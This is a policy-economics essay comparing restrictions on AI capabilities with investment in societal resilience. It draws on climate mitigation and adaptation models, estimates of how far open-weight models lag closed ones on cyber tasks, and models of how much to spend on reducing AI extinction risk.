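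In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Frontier policies can concentrate on a few very large computing clusters, but policies aimed at a fixed capability have to cover more and more people as it gets cheaper. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect because of the traces in the soil.

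She therefore rejects indefinite restriction as a way to stop terrorist misuse, but she supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start preparing before the capability arrives. Her argument covers people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

However, delay doesn't automatically make restrictions and defences complements. They are complements in the following example. Suppose a defence takes nine months to build and then stops 90% of the harm. The capability would normally spread after five months, but a restriction could delay it by another four. Suppose also that attackers do $100 million of damage as soon as they get the capability and nothing afterwards. The defence alone would arrive too late and the restriction alone would only postpone the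 damage, but together they would prevent $90 million of it.

Now suppose that the damage comes steadily, at $10 million a month, and the planner looks two years ahead. The defence saves $135 million whether the capability spreads in month five or month nine, because it starts working in month nine either way. The restriction still prevents four months of damage, but it adds nothing to the value of the defence. If the restriction lasts until month 15, the defence saves only $81 million, because less harm is left for it to stop.

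Delaying attackers' access to a new model raises the value of resilience when the first wave of attacks is unusually damaging or when building defences in a hurry costs more. Early cyberattacks may often be unusually damaging, since a newly found software flaw is most useful to criminals before anyone has patched it. Once the defence is ready, keeping the restriction in place reduces the defence's value, which gives the planner a reason to relax the restriction. The restriction must also exempt defenders, whose work may otherwise be delayed by as many months as the attackers'. That is a reason to give defenders access first, as some restricted releases did in 2026.

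### How long defenders have

The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its earlier estimate on the same index was three months.

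The lag for cyber skills seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models directly and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because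 it ran fewer simulations and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber skills, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working range, but it describes how quickly open models caught up with older closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps.

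Other tests suggest that open models were still some way from matching the newest capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, outperformed GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and CAISI but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

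Toner suggests ways defenders could use four to seven months, though she stresses that she is no expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could teach infrastructure operators about the coming threats, build new capabilities into defensive software and plan for recovery after a major attack. For pandemics, they could screen purchases of key materials, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens.

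Some of this could plausibly be ready in time. An organisation can test its backups and write a recovery plan within a few months, and a government can order masks. Overhauling the security of a national power grid or developing a broad-spectrum antiviral would almost certainly take years, so a delay of a few months makes investing in them more valuable only if the work is already nearly finished.

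People also disagree about whether openness speeds up defence. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, thinks Delangue overstates the point, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right, because Hugging Face had staff who could use a new model immediately, and many hospitals have no such staff.

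AI capabilities also keep growing while defenders are working. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven. Defenders who finished preparing for one capability on time would already be late in starting on the next. Toner worries that several new threats will arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and thinks society's chances would then be poor. Defenders would be overloaded as well as late, because the same people would have to respond to all of these threats.

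A buffer can also end early without anyone releasing a new model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) examines improvements that come from how people use a model after training. One is to spend more computing on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on each problem. Another is to build a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Once someone publishes the recipe for a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. A planner who counts on a six-month buffer could lose it if a new scaffold makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

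This strengthens the case for starting slow projects when a capability is forecast, before it exists. It also favours defences that work against many attacks, such as reliable backups, over those that depend on knowing exactly which capability will spread next.

### The value of waiting

Some preventive measures are large, one-off commitments that a government can't easily reverse. When future harm is uncertain, it may be better to wait and learn more before making one, even if acting now looks worthwhile on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value.

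Strand (2014), in *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation*, applies this idea to climate change. In his model, climate damage follows a geometric Brownian motion, meaning it changes by random percentages, and it tends to grow over time. Mitigation is "lumpy", meaning it comes in whole blocks, and the planner chooses when to pay for one.

Adaptation lowers both the expected damage and the spread of possible outcomes. Lower expected damage gives the planner less reason to mitigate, but a narrower spread leaves less to learn by waiting, so the planner mitigates sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on the type of adaptation.

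Strand finds that the variance effect can be the larger one if adaptation reduces damage proportionally for any given climate impact. When it is, adaptation brings mitigation forward, and the two are complements. If adaptation instead shifts the whole growth path of damage downwards, they are always substitutes. The abstract of Strand's 2011 working paper reverses the two effects, but the published version fits the usual logic of options, in which less uncertainty makes waiting less valuable.

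The working paper calls the proportional kind "reactive" adaptation and the other kind "anticipatory". It also allows reactive adaptation to vary continuously. For AI, a reactive measure might be hiring more incident responders as attacks increase, and an anticipatory one might be redesigning networks so that losses grow more slowly. The results plausibly differ because responders added as losses rise do most to limit the worst outcomes, which narrows the range of outcomes, whereas slower growth in losses mainly lowers the average loss.

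A hypothetical example separates the two effects. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI developers would prevent all further harm but cost $100 million to set up, which the government could never recover. Without the scheme, misuse will cause $10 million in harm this year and, with equal probability, either $20 million or $180 million in all later years combined. The government will know which by next year.

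Setting up the scheme now costs $100 million, and never setting it up costs $110 million on average. The government should wait a year, which costs only $70 million on average. It would lose $10 million this year and then either accept $20 million of harm or pay $100 million for the scheme.

If resilience narrowed the later outcomes to $90 million or $110 million, their average would stay the same, but waiting would cost $105 million, so the government should act now. If resilience halved every loss instead, the scheme would never be worth its price.

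In this example, resilience that lowers the cost of every possible future can never bring the scheme forward, because it only makes waiting cheaper. The narrower range brought it forward because the cost of the milder outcome rose from $20 million to $90 million. This could happen if defences needed costly upkeep even when few attacks came, and the licensing scheme would make that upkeep unnecessary. The example doesn't refute Strand's result, since his model is much richer, but it suggests that the variance effect dominates only in fairly special circumstances.

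In AI, the irreversible step is often releasing a model. A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public, so the option value of waiting favours keeping the model restricted. Better resilience lowers the expected harm from a release and may also leave less to learn by waiting. Both effects favour releasing sooner, which makes resilience and restriction substitutes. The argument that resilience and prevention are complements applies better to an institution such as a licensing authority, which is slow to build and hard to dismantle, than to an access rule that a company can change in a day.

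### Shared costs

Prevention and resilience often need the same information. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. A developer can use the results to decide whether to release the model, and a health ministry can use them to decide which medicines to stockpile. AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are also useful for both, since they indicate how long a restriction might last and how quickly defenders need to work.

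Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require the largest developers to evaluate the risks of their capabilities spreading and set up ways to share what they find. This would support both closer oversight of those developers and early work on defences. Incident reports can also help with both prevention and defence, since the same report can be used to warn other possible victims of a new attack and to identify which requests a developer's model should have refused.

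To include shared costs in the basic model, replace the two separate bills for x units of prevention and y units of resilience with a joint cost, C(x,y). The planner now minimises p(x)L(y) + C(x,y), and the cross-derivative becomes:

p′(x)L′(y) + C_xy

The first term is positive and makes the measures substitutes, as before. The second term, C_xy, is how much the cost of the next unit of prevention changes when resilience increases by one unit. It is negative if work on resilience makes prevention cheaper. The measures become complements when this saving exceeds the benefit lost to overlap.

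The same thing can happen with a single large shared expense. Suppose an upstream project and a downstream project both need an evaluation programme that costs $10 million. Each project costs another $5 million and would prevent $12 million of harm on its own. Because they overlap, the two together would prevent $22 million rather than $24 million.

With the evaluation included, either project alone costs $15 million and loses $3 million. Both together cost $20 million and gain $2 million, so the planner buys both. If the downstream project's own price rose from $5 million to $8 million, the planner would drop both, even though the upstream project's price hadn't changed.

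This holds only if the planner can still avoid paying for the evaluation. If the law already requires the tests, or a developer has already run them, each project's benefits have to exceed only its own $5 million cost. The projects are then linked only by their overlapping benefits, which makes them substitutes again. Shared costs also matter less when information is a small part of the total cost, as it probably is when most of the money goes to replacing old equipment or stockpiling medicine.

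Information that is useful for one investment may need more work before it is useful for the other. AISI's simulated networks provide a good deal of evidence about how far a model can get by itself, which helps with decisions about releasing it. They provide less evidence about whether a particular hospital could stop the attack, because they lack the defensive tools and staff that a well-protected organisation would have. According to Goemans and colleagues, some developers have begun to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. The answer would be more useful to both sides, helping a developer choose its safeguards and giving defenders a more realistic picture of the attackers to prepare for.

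## What climate models found, and what carries over to AI

Since the early 1990s, climate economists have quantified the tradeoff between cutting emissions and adapting to warming, mainly with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the world economy to the climate. Nobody has built a comparable model for AI harms. Some of the climate results carry over to AI, but AI's speed reverses part of the advice on timing.

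### From emissions to an optimal policy

One of the best-known integrated assessment models is the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), which the economist William Nordhaus developed. In each ten-year period, the model's economy produces output and emits carbon dioxide. The gas builds up in the atmosphere and raises the temperature. A damage function then converts the temperature into lost output:

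damage as a share of output = a₁T + a₂T²

Here T is the rise in temperature since 1900, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers. People consume or invest whatever output is left, and investment increases output in later periods.

The model's planner can also pay to cut emissions, which leaves less to consume now but reduces damage later. A computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that makes people best off over the whole period. Economists call this path the optimal policy. The modeller chooses a discount rate, which sets how much less later consumption counts.

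Nordhaus built adaptation into the damage function by assuming that people would adapt as well as they could, so nobody could use DICE to ask what would happen if they adapted more or less. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, made adaptation a separate choice by splitting the damage function into three parts, each a share of world output:

gross damage = 0.0012T + 0.0023T^2.32

residual damage = gross damage × (1 − P)

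cost of adaptation = 0.115 × P^3.6

P is the fraction of gross damage that adaptation prevents, from 0 to 1. The exponent of 3.6 makes each further increase in P much more expensive than the last. De Bruin and colleagues chose the numbers so that residual damage and the cost of adaptation together matched the original damages in DICE. They also kept to ranges from earlier research, such as adaptation making up 7% to 25% of the total cost when carbon dioxide doubled from its original concentration.

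The table below works through these equations for three temperatures, using the value of P that minimises the total cost in each case.

| Warming (°C) | Gross damage (% of output) | Share prevented by adaptation | Cost of adaptation (% of output) | Residual damage (% of output) | Total cost (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 22% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2.3 | 1.86 | 30% | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
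| 3.5 | 4.63 | 43% | 0.55 | 2.64 | 3.19 |

Limiting warming to 2.3°C instead of 3.5°C would save about 2.8% of output without adaptation but only about 1.7% with it, so adaptation removes more than a third of the value of that mitigation. The same mitigation also cuts spending on adaptation from 0.55% of output to 0.16%. Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes in the economist's sense, as de Bruin and colleagues describe them.

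In the full model, the planner still invests in both emissions cuts and adaptation. Adaptation prevents 33% of gross damage on average, and the first 15% is very cheap. But preventing 80% of the damage at 2.3°C would cost about 5% of output, more than twice the damage. This steep rise in cost is why *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) found that spending far too much on adaptation can be very harmful.

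In AD-DICE, a planner who could use only one of the two would do better with adaptation. It brings larger net benefits than mitigation until about 2140, because the climate responds slowly and mitigation brings few benefits in the first 60 years. A higher discount rate therefore shifts the best policy towards adaptation, and de Bruin and colleagues warn that governments that look only at the near future may adapt too much and mitigate too little.

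The ranking depends on some generous assumptions about adaptation. In the model, adaptation always brings its benefits in the same decade as the spending, which is reasonable for air conditioning but less so for sea walls. The model also treats the world as a single region and leaves out uncertainty and irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. De Bruin and colleagues accept that more fundamental changes to these assumptions could alter the ranking.

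### A different kind of complement

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2011) used a more detailed model, AD-WITCH, with twelve regions and several kinds of adaptation. Anticipatory measures, such as coastal defences, take five years to start working and then wear out gradually. Reactive measures, such as air conditioning, work immediately, but people have to keep paying for them. Countries can also build their capacity to adapt, for example by improving weather services and early warning systems.

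In AD-DICE, the planner decides how much mitigation is worthwhile. In the main AD-WITCH runs, countries have already agreed to keep greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the model calculates the cheapest way to do it. The table shows costs from 2005 to 2100 in trillions of US dollars, with later costs discounted at 3% a year.

| | Adaptation only | Mitigation only | Both |
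|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on mitigation | 0 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Spending on adaptation | 7.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Residual damage | 36.5 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Total | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

Bosello and colleagues concluded that mitigation and adaptation are "complements rather than substitutes". They meant that adaptation lowers the cost of meeting the target, by about $0.3 trillion, or 0.4% of the total. In the journal version, *Adaptation can help mitigation* (2013), Bosello, Carraro and De Cian described the two as "strategic complements rather than mutually exclusive", which is a weaker claim and describes the result better.

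The figures don't show that mitigation and adaptation are complements in the economist's sense. Adding mitigation cuts spending on adaptation by about half, as one would expect of substitutes. Adding adaptation raises spending on mitigation by 9%, but this doesn't establish that they are complements, because the target fixes the concentration of greenhouse gases in advance and the planner can't respond to cheaper adaptation by choosing a looser target. Bosello and colleagues refer to "mild substitutability" in the 2011 paper. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Ingham and colleagues, who generally found substitutes.

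The table also shows that adaptation alone is much cheaper than any policy that meets the target. But the damage function leaves out catastrophic events, which are a large part of the reason for the target. Adaptation does almost nothing to limit warming, so Bosello and colleagues consider it nearly useless for making such catastrophes less likely.

Under the target, mitigation comes first and most adaptation comes decades later. In 2030, the world spends $1,149 billion on mitigation and only $6 billion on adaptation. By 2100, it spends $2,133 billion on mitigation and $1,021 billion on adaptation. Mitigation has to start early because energy infrastructure such as power stations takes a long time to replace, and emission cuts take a long time to affect the temperature. Adaptation works faster, so much of it can wait until damage is high.

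This result is compatible with AD-DICE, in which adaptation does more good in the early decades, because AD-DICE shows when the benefits arrive and AD-WITCH shows when countries have to spend the money. De Bruin and colleagues also recommend investing in mitigation early, even though most of its benefits come much later.

### Can adaptation replace a degree of mitigation?

Klein and colleagues at the Stockholm Environment Institute object to using such models to trade one policy for the other. They think it is unrealistic to suppose that the world could warm by 3°C and still meet a 2°C target by adding "1°C of adaptation".

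In the AD-DICE equations, the best level of adaptation at 3°C leaves residual damage of about 2.1% of output, roughly the same as the gross damage at 2.4°C. Adaptation therefore seems to offset about 0.6°C of warming, or 0.4°C after subtracting its cost. A government might conclude that it could allow that much extra warming.

Warren, Benzie and colleagues (2012) argue in *Scoping study* that adaptation can't replace mitigation in a predictable and reliably quantifiable way. Most adaptation is local or national, and its cost and feasibility vary greatly between regions and sectors. It also has physical limits that can't be changed, and financial and social limits that are hard to measure. Comparing adaptation with mitigation is also ambiguous, because people in a 2°C world might have adapted too.

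These objections apply to several modeling choices. AD-DICE uses a single value of P for the whole world, which hides places where adaptation is impossible. In AD-WITCH, enough spending can bring residual damage arbitrarily close to zero, so adaptation has no hard limit. Both models also assume that people choose the best amount of adaptation, but Klein and colleagues think most models overestimate how much adaptation will happen. They also think the models tend to underestimate climate damage.

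If they are right, the world needs more mitigation than the models suggest. This is consistent with the finding that mitigation and adaptation are substitutes, because when people adapt less than expected, more damage remains for mitigation to prevent, which makes mitigation more valuable. The objection is to assuming we know how much of one can replace the other. A government would face the same problem if it tried to calculate how far another £1 billion spent on hospital backups would raise the level of AI capability it could safely allow.

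### Warming accumulates, but capabilities can be copied

Incomplete prevention may be worth much less for AI than for the climate, which favours spending on preparation. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, so if nine countries cut their emissions and a tenth doesn't, the nine still reduce the damage. But an AI capability can appear after a single training run, and once a developer publishes the model's weights, other people can easily copy them. If nine developers restrict a dangerous capability and a tenth publishes a model that has it, the restrictions may achieve very little. Bernardi and colleagues expect some countries to remain permissive even if others require safeguards.

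In the short run, AI's speed strengthens the case for preventing harms at the source. Restricting a dangerous model can prevent misuse on the day the restriction takes effect, whereas emission cuts take decades to produce most of their benefits. But the restriction's benefit may also end quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates suggest that open models catch up in cyber skills within about four to seven months.

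Society also has less time to build defences against AI harms. In AD-WITCH, a sea wall takes five years to start working, but damage grows slowly enough for countries to plan ahead. Suppose a new AI capability spreads six months after it appears, and the best defence takes five years to build. To have the defence ready in time, the planner has to start four and a half years before the capability exists. Slow downstream projects therefore need money much earlier than adaptation does in AD-WITCH.

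This can also reverse the effect of impatience. In AD-DICE, governments that care mostly about the near future favour adaptation because its benefits come sooner. With AI, the restriction may bring benefits immediately, while replacing insecure equipment in a power grid may take years. An impatient government might therefore rely too much on restrictions and keep postponing work on the grid.

### A few developers at first, many later

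Emissions come from vehicles, farms, factories and power stations all over the world, whereas a new AI capability usually starts with a few developers and spreads to many more as training gets cheaper.

Suppose supervising each developer with a particular capability costs $2 million a year. Supervision would cost $6 million for three developers and $120 million for 60, and with 60 the regulator would be more likely to miss one. This favours spending on prevention early and moving money to preparing society as the capability spreads.

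AD-WITCH also puts mitigation first, but for a different reason. Its later pattern differs too, with countries having to keep cutting emissions throughout the century and spending more on mitigation than on adaptation in every period. There may be little point in paying to restrict a single AI capability once almost anyone can get it, but a planner might still spend steadily on upstream measures overall because new capabilities keep appearing at the frontier.

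### Attackers respond to defences

Unlike a storm hitting a sea wall, a criminal blocked by a spam filter can adapt by rewriting the email or choosing another victim. A defence against deliberate misuse may therefore become less effective even if its owner maintains it well.

In AD-WITCH, anticipatory defences lose 10% of their value each year. At that rate, keeping $100 million of defences in place costs $10 million a year. If attackers made half of the defences obsolete each year, it would cost $50 million a year. Estimates that leave out how quickly defences lose value overstate the benefit of downstream measures, so correcting them favours upstream spending.

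However, attackers can also respond to upstream measures by looking for jailbreaks or switching to a model with weaker safeguards. The comparison therefore depends on whether the restriction or the defence is easier to get around. A criminal who can switch models in an afternoon may find it much harder to defeat offline backups. This difference matters much less for accidents, because a faulty AI system that makes mistakes in a hospital isn't necessarily trying to defeat the hospital's checks.

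Adaptive attackers are another reason to prefer broad defences within a downstream budget. A filter trained on last year's phishing emails may need constant updating, while a rule that two people must approve any large payment still helps when criminals change their wording.

### Harm, benefits and defence from the same capability

Carbon dioxide is mostly a byproduct of things people want, such as electricity and transport. Cutting emissions can be expensive, but people can often get the same services from cleaner sources. With AI, however, the dangerous capability may be what legitimate users want. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps engineers fix them but also helps criminals exploit them.

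Restrictions can block useful work along with the harm, which favours downstream measures. Bernardi and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights can encourage innovation, reduce market concentration and let outsiders examine the model. Publishing weights has also led to serious harm, including fake sexual images of real people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A narrow restriction, such as having a model refuse to write fraudulent emails, may block very little useful work.

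AI can also make defences cheaper. If a capable AI model halves the cost of finding and fixing software flaws, the planner should buy more patching and, in the basic model, less restriction. But if a broad restriction also keeps the AI model from defenders, patching stays expensive. More prevention then raises the cost of resilience, so C_xy in the earlier notation becomes positive and the two investments become stronger substitutes.

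According to de Bruin and colleagues, a malaria study by Tol and Dowlatabadi found a similar effect in climate policy, where overly ambitious mitigation could make the effects of climate change worse by reducing people's capacity to adapt. For AI, this adds to the case for exempting defenders from restrictions.

### No common unit and no damage function

Climate models can compare mitigation and adaptation because both reduce the damage from warming. Mitigation limits the temperature rise, and adaptation reduces the damage at a given temperature. AI has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide or a degree of warming. Researchers can measure computing power, test scores or the length of tasks that a model completes, but nobody knows how to convert these into expected loss. The same test score might correspond to very different losses in two countries, depending on who can use the model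 and how well hospitals and banks have prepared.

Even for the climate, the damage function remains very uncertain. The UK Government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 3* describes economic damage from climate change as substantial but uncertain in size. When Bosello and colleagues built AD-WITCH, some estimates showed regions gaining from warming. The model couldn't represent adaptation in a region that gained, so they used other estimates or, where those also showed gains, set a level of damage themselves.

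Errors in the damage function can greatly change the adaptation budget. When Bosello and colleagues roughly doubled climate damage in AD-WITCH runs without mitigation, optimal adaptation spending in 2030 rose from about $8 billion to $97 billion. When they also gave future outcomes more weight, it rose to $217 billion. A planner for AI harms would struggle to estimate the damage to within a factor of two, so a precise optimal split between prevention and preparation would mean very little.

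Fixing a target first, as AD-WITCH does, doesn't avoid the problem. A limit on greenhouse gas concentrations applies to the whole atmosphere, and scientists can measure whether the world is meeting it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. But a threshold covers only the developers that adopt it, and two developers may test for it differently.

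The lack of a damage function favours measures that remain worthwhile across a wide range of possible losses, and spending on research that would narrow that range. Unlike the other differences, it doesn't favour either upstream or downstream spending.

Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. In the AD-WITCH policy that combines mitigation and adaptation, adaptation accounts for about 10% of total spending on the two over the century, but its share rises from under 1% in 2030 to 32% in 2100. A single percentage is a poor guide to the right split even for climate policy, so it would be a mistake to use either 27% or 10% as a target for AI.

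### Which climate findings survive

The finding that mitigation and adaptation are substitutes doesn't depend on the exact size of climate damage, so it also applies to AI harms that society can absorb or repair. There are exceptions, such as a restriction that gives defenders time to finish a patch. Investing in both also still makes sense where the cost of preventing more harm rises steeply. A hospital may be able to prevent many attacks cheaply with basic security, but stopping nearly all of them could cost more than the remaining damage.

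The advice to start slow work early also applies to AI, but there the slow work is often downstream. The planner therefore can't copy the AD-WITCH schedule, which leaves most downstream spending until later.

The AD-WITCH results also support building the capacity to adapt before spending heavily on particular measures. When the model includes no mitigation, 44% of adaptation spending goes to building this capacity in 2030 and 16% in 2100. Those percentages come from the model's assumptions and don't apply to AI, but the order still makes sense, because a hospital can't make much use of a new security tool until it has staff who can run it.

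De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2010), in *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective*, show that separating adaptation from the damage function doesn't change the best level of mitigation if the original function already assumed the best level of adaptation. An estimate of AI harm may similarly assume that companies will patch their software and hospitals will keep backups. A planner who then relaxes restrictions because of those patches and backups counts them twice. If the estimate assumes defences that nobody has built, the planner needs more prevention than it suggests, at least until those defences exist.

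## How a planner would divide the budget

Neither AD-DICE nor AD-WITCH covers irreversible catastrophes. Leaving them out would be a bigger mistake for AI than for climate, because some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, which no amount of resilience could repair. A planner therefore has to decide how much to spend on making such a catastrophe less likely, and work out how that changes the case for resilience.

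### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Economists often put a money value on small changes in the risk of death. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

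In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole population. This person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the future to people already alive, and β discounts that future. At the best level of spending:

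u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left-hand side is what the last dollar would have been worth as consumption. The right-hand side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the future. This is the basic model's rule for prevention, with the value of the whole future in place of the loss L(y).

The result depends on how spending changes the risk, for which Jones assumes:

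δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α measures how quickly it does so. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, spending can remove up to half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. According to the equation, this would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

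Halving the initial risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. Giving future generations as much total weight as today's population raises it to 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%. The published version also includes the finding that spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases.

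The planner spends nothing when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, some spending is worthwhile only if:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the planner should spend nothing. The planner should also spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

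The weakest part of the calculation is probably its assumption about how much spending reduces extinction risk, which nobody has measured. At the baseline optimum of 15.8% of GDP, the assumed equation implies that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by about 0.27% of its current level. Jones also gives a rough estimate in which the same increase lowers the risk by 0.01%, and this supports spending about 1.8% of GDP.

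In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risks would also affect how AI develops. Jones takes AI development as given and counts only the money spent on safety, which leaves out the benefits lost if safety measures delay useful AI systems.

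Lashkari estimates that the US currently spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate mitigation and prevention. Even the low end of Jones's recommendations, about $850 per American a year, would make AI safety a programme of similar size.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Their model concerns transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. If such an AI took over the main decisions and had the right goals, growth might rise from 1.75% a year to 30%. In the simplest version of the model, everyone would die immediately if its goals were wrong.

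With a discount rate of 3% and the level of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would build this AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. With somewhat lower risk aversion, the planner would accept a 45% chance.

This difference comes from θ, which sets risk aversion in the model. When θ is 1, satisfaction rises without limit as people get richer, so enough growth can compensate for a large risk. When θ is 1.5, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, so even extraordinary growth adds little.

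The claim that society should accept almost no risk depends not only on a realistic level of risk aversion but also on how close people already are to the ceiling on satisfaction. The model sets satisfaction to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and the results in the tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, they already have more than 99% of the satisfaction that any amount of consumption could bring. If they consumed only 100 times the minimum, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%.

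Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, a planner facing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. Because consumption in the model grows by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

These are maximum prices for a guarantee of safety, which no one can currently buy. The model doesn't link spending to risk, so it can't show how much a planner should spend on safety research that might only partly work. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They may well be right, but their conclusion also requires safety work that reduces the risk at an acceptable price. Jones's model includes that condition, and it isn't met in a third of the simulations.

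The planner cannot choose between prevention and resilience in either model. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, comes closer by making the probability of extinction depend on both dangerous capabilities and defensive capacity. Spending can restrain those capabilities or build defences. But much of the value of defences comes from limiting smaller harms, such as hospital outages and thefts, which these extinction models leave out.

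### Adding a loss that nobody can repair

To include both kinds of harm, split the loss from an event into two parts. L(y) is the absorbable part, which shrinks as the planner buys more resilience. E is the irreversible part, such as extinction, which resilience doesn't change. Expected loss is now:

p(x)[L(y) + E]

The planner's two conditions become:

−p′(x)[L(y) + E] = c_x

−p(x)L′(y) = c_y

The irreversible loss, E, affects only the return to prevention. If an event that does $100 million of absorbable damage would also cause an irreversible loss worth $900 million, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth $10 million instead of $1 million. The return to resilience at any given level of prevention stays the same, because resilience reduces only the absorbable damage.

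However, the planner will respond to a larger E by spending more on prevention, which makes the event rarer and resilience less useful. An irreversible loss therefore raises the prevention budget and lowers the resilience budget, even though it doesn't directly affect the value of resilience.

Prevention and resilience are still substitutes, because adding E leaves the cross-derivative unchanged. But the planner's response to cheaper resilience is weaker. As before, dx/dc_y = p′(x)L′(y)/D, but now:

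D = p(x)p″(x)[L(y) + E]L″(y) − [p′(x)L′(y)]²

For given x and y, a larger E increases D and so reduces the response. Better backups reduce the absorbable damage that prevention would avert, but they don't reduce the irreversible loss, which may be most of the reason for prevention.

The table extends the earlier invented example. Expected loss, in millions of dollars a year, is 200/((1+x)(1+y)) + E/(1+x), and each unit of prevention or resilience initially costs $1 million. The last column shows how much less prevention the planner buys when the price of resilience halves.

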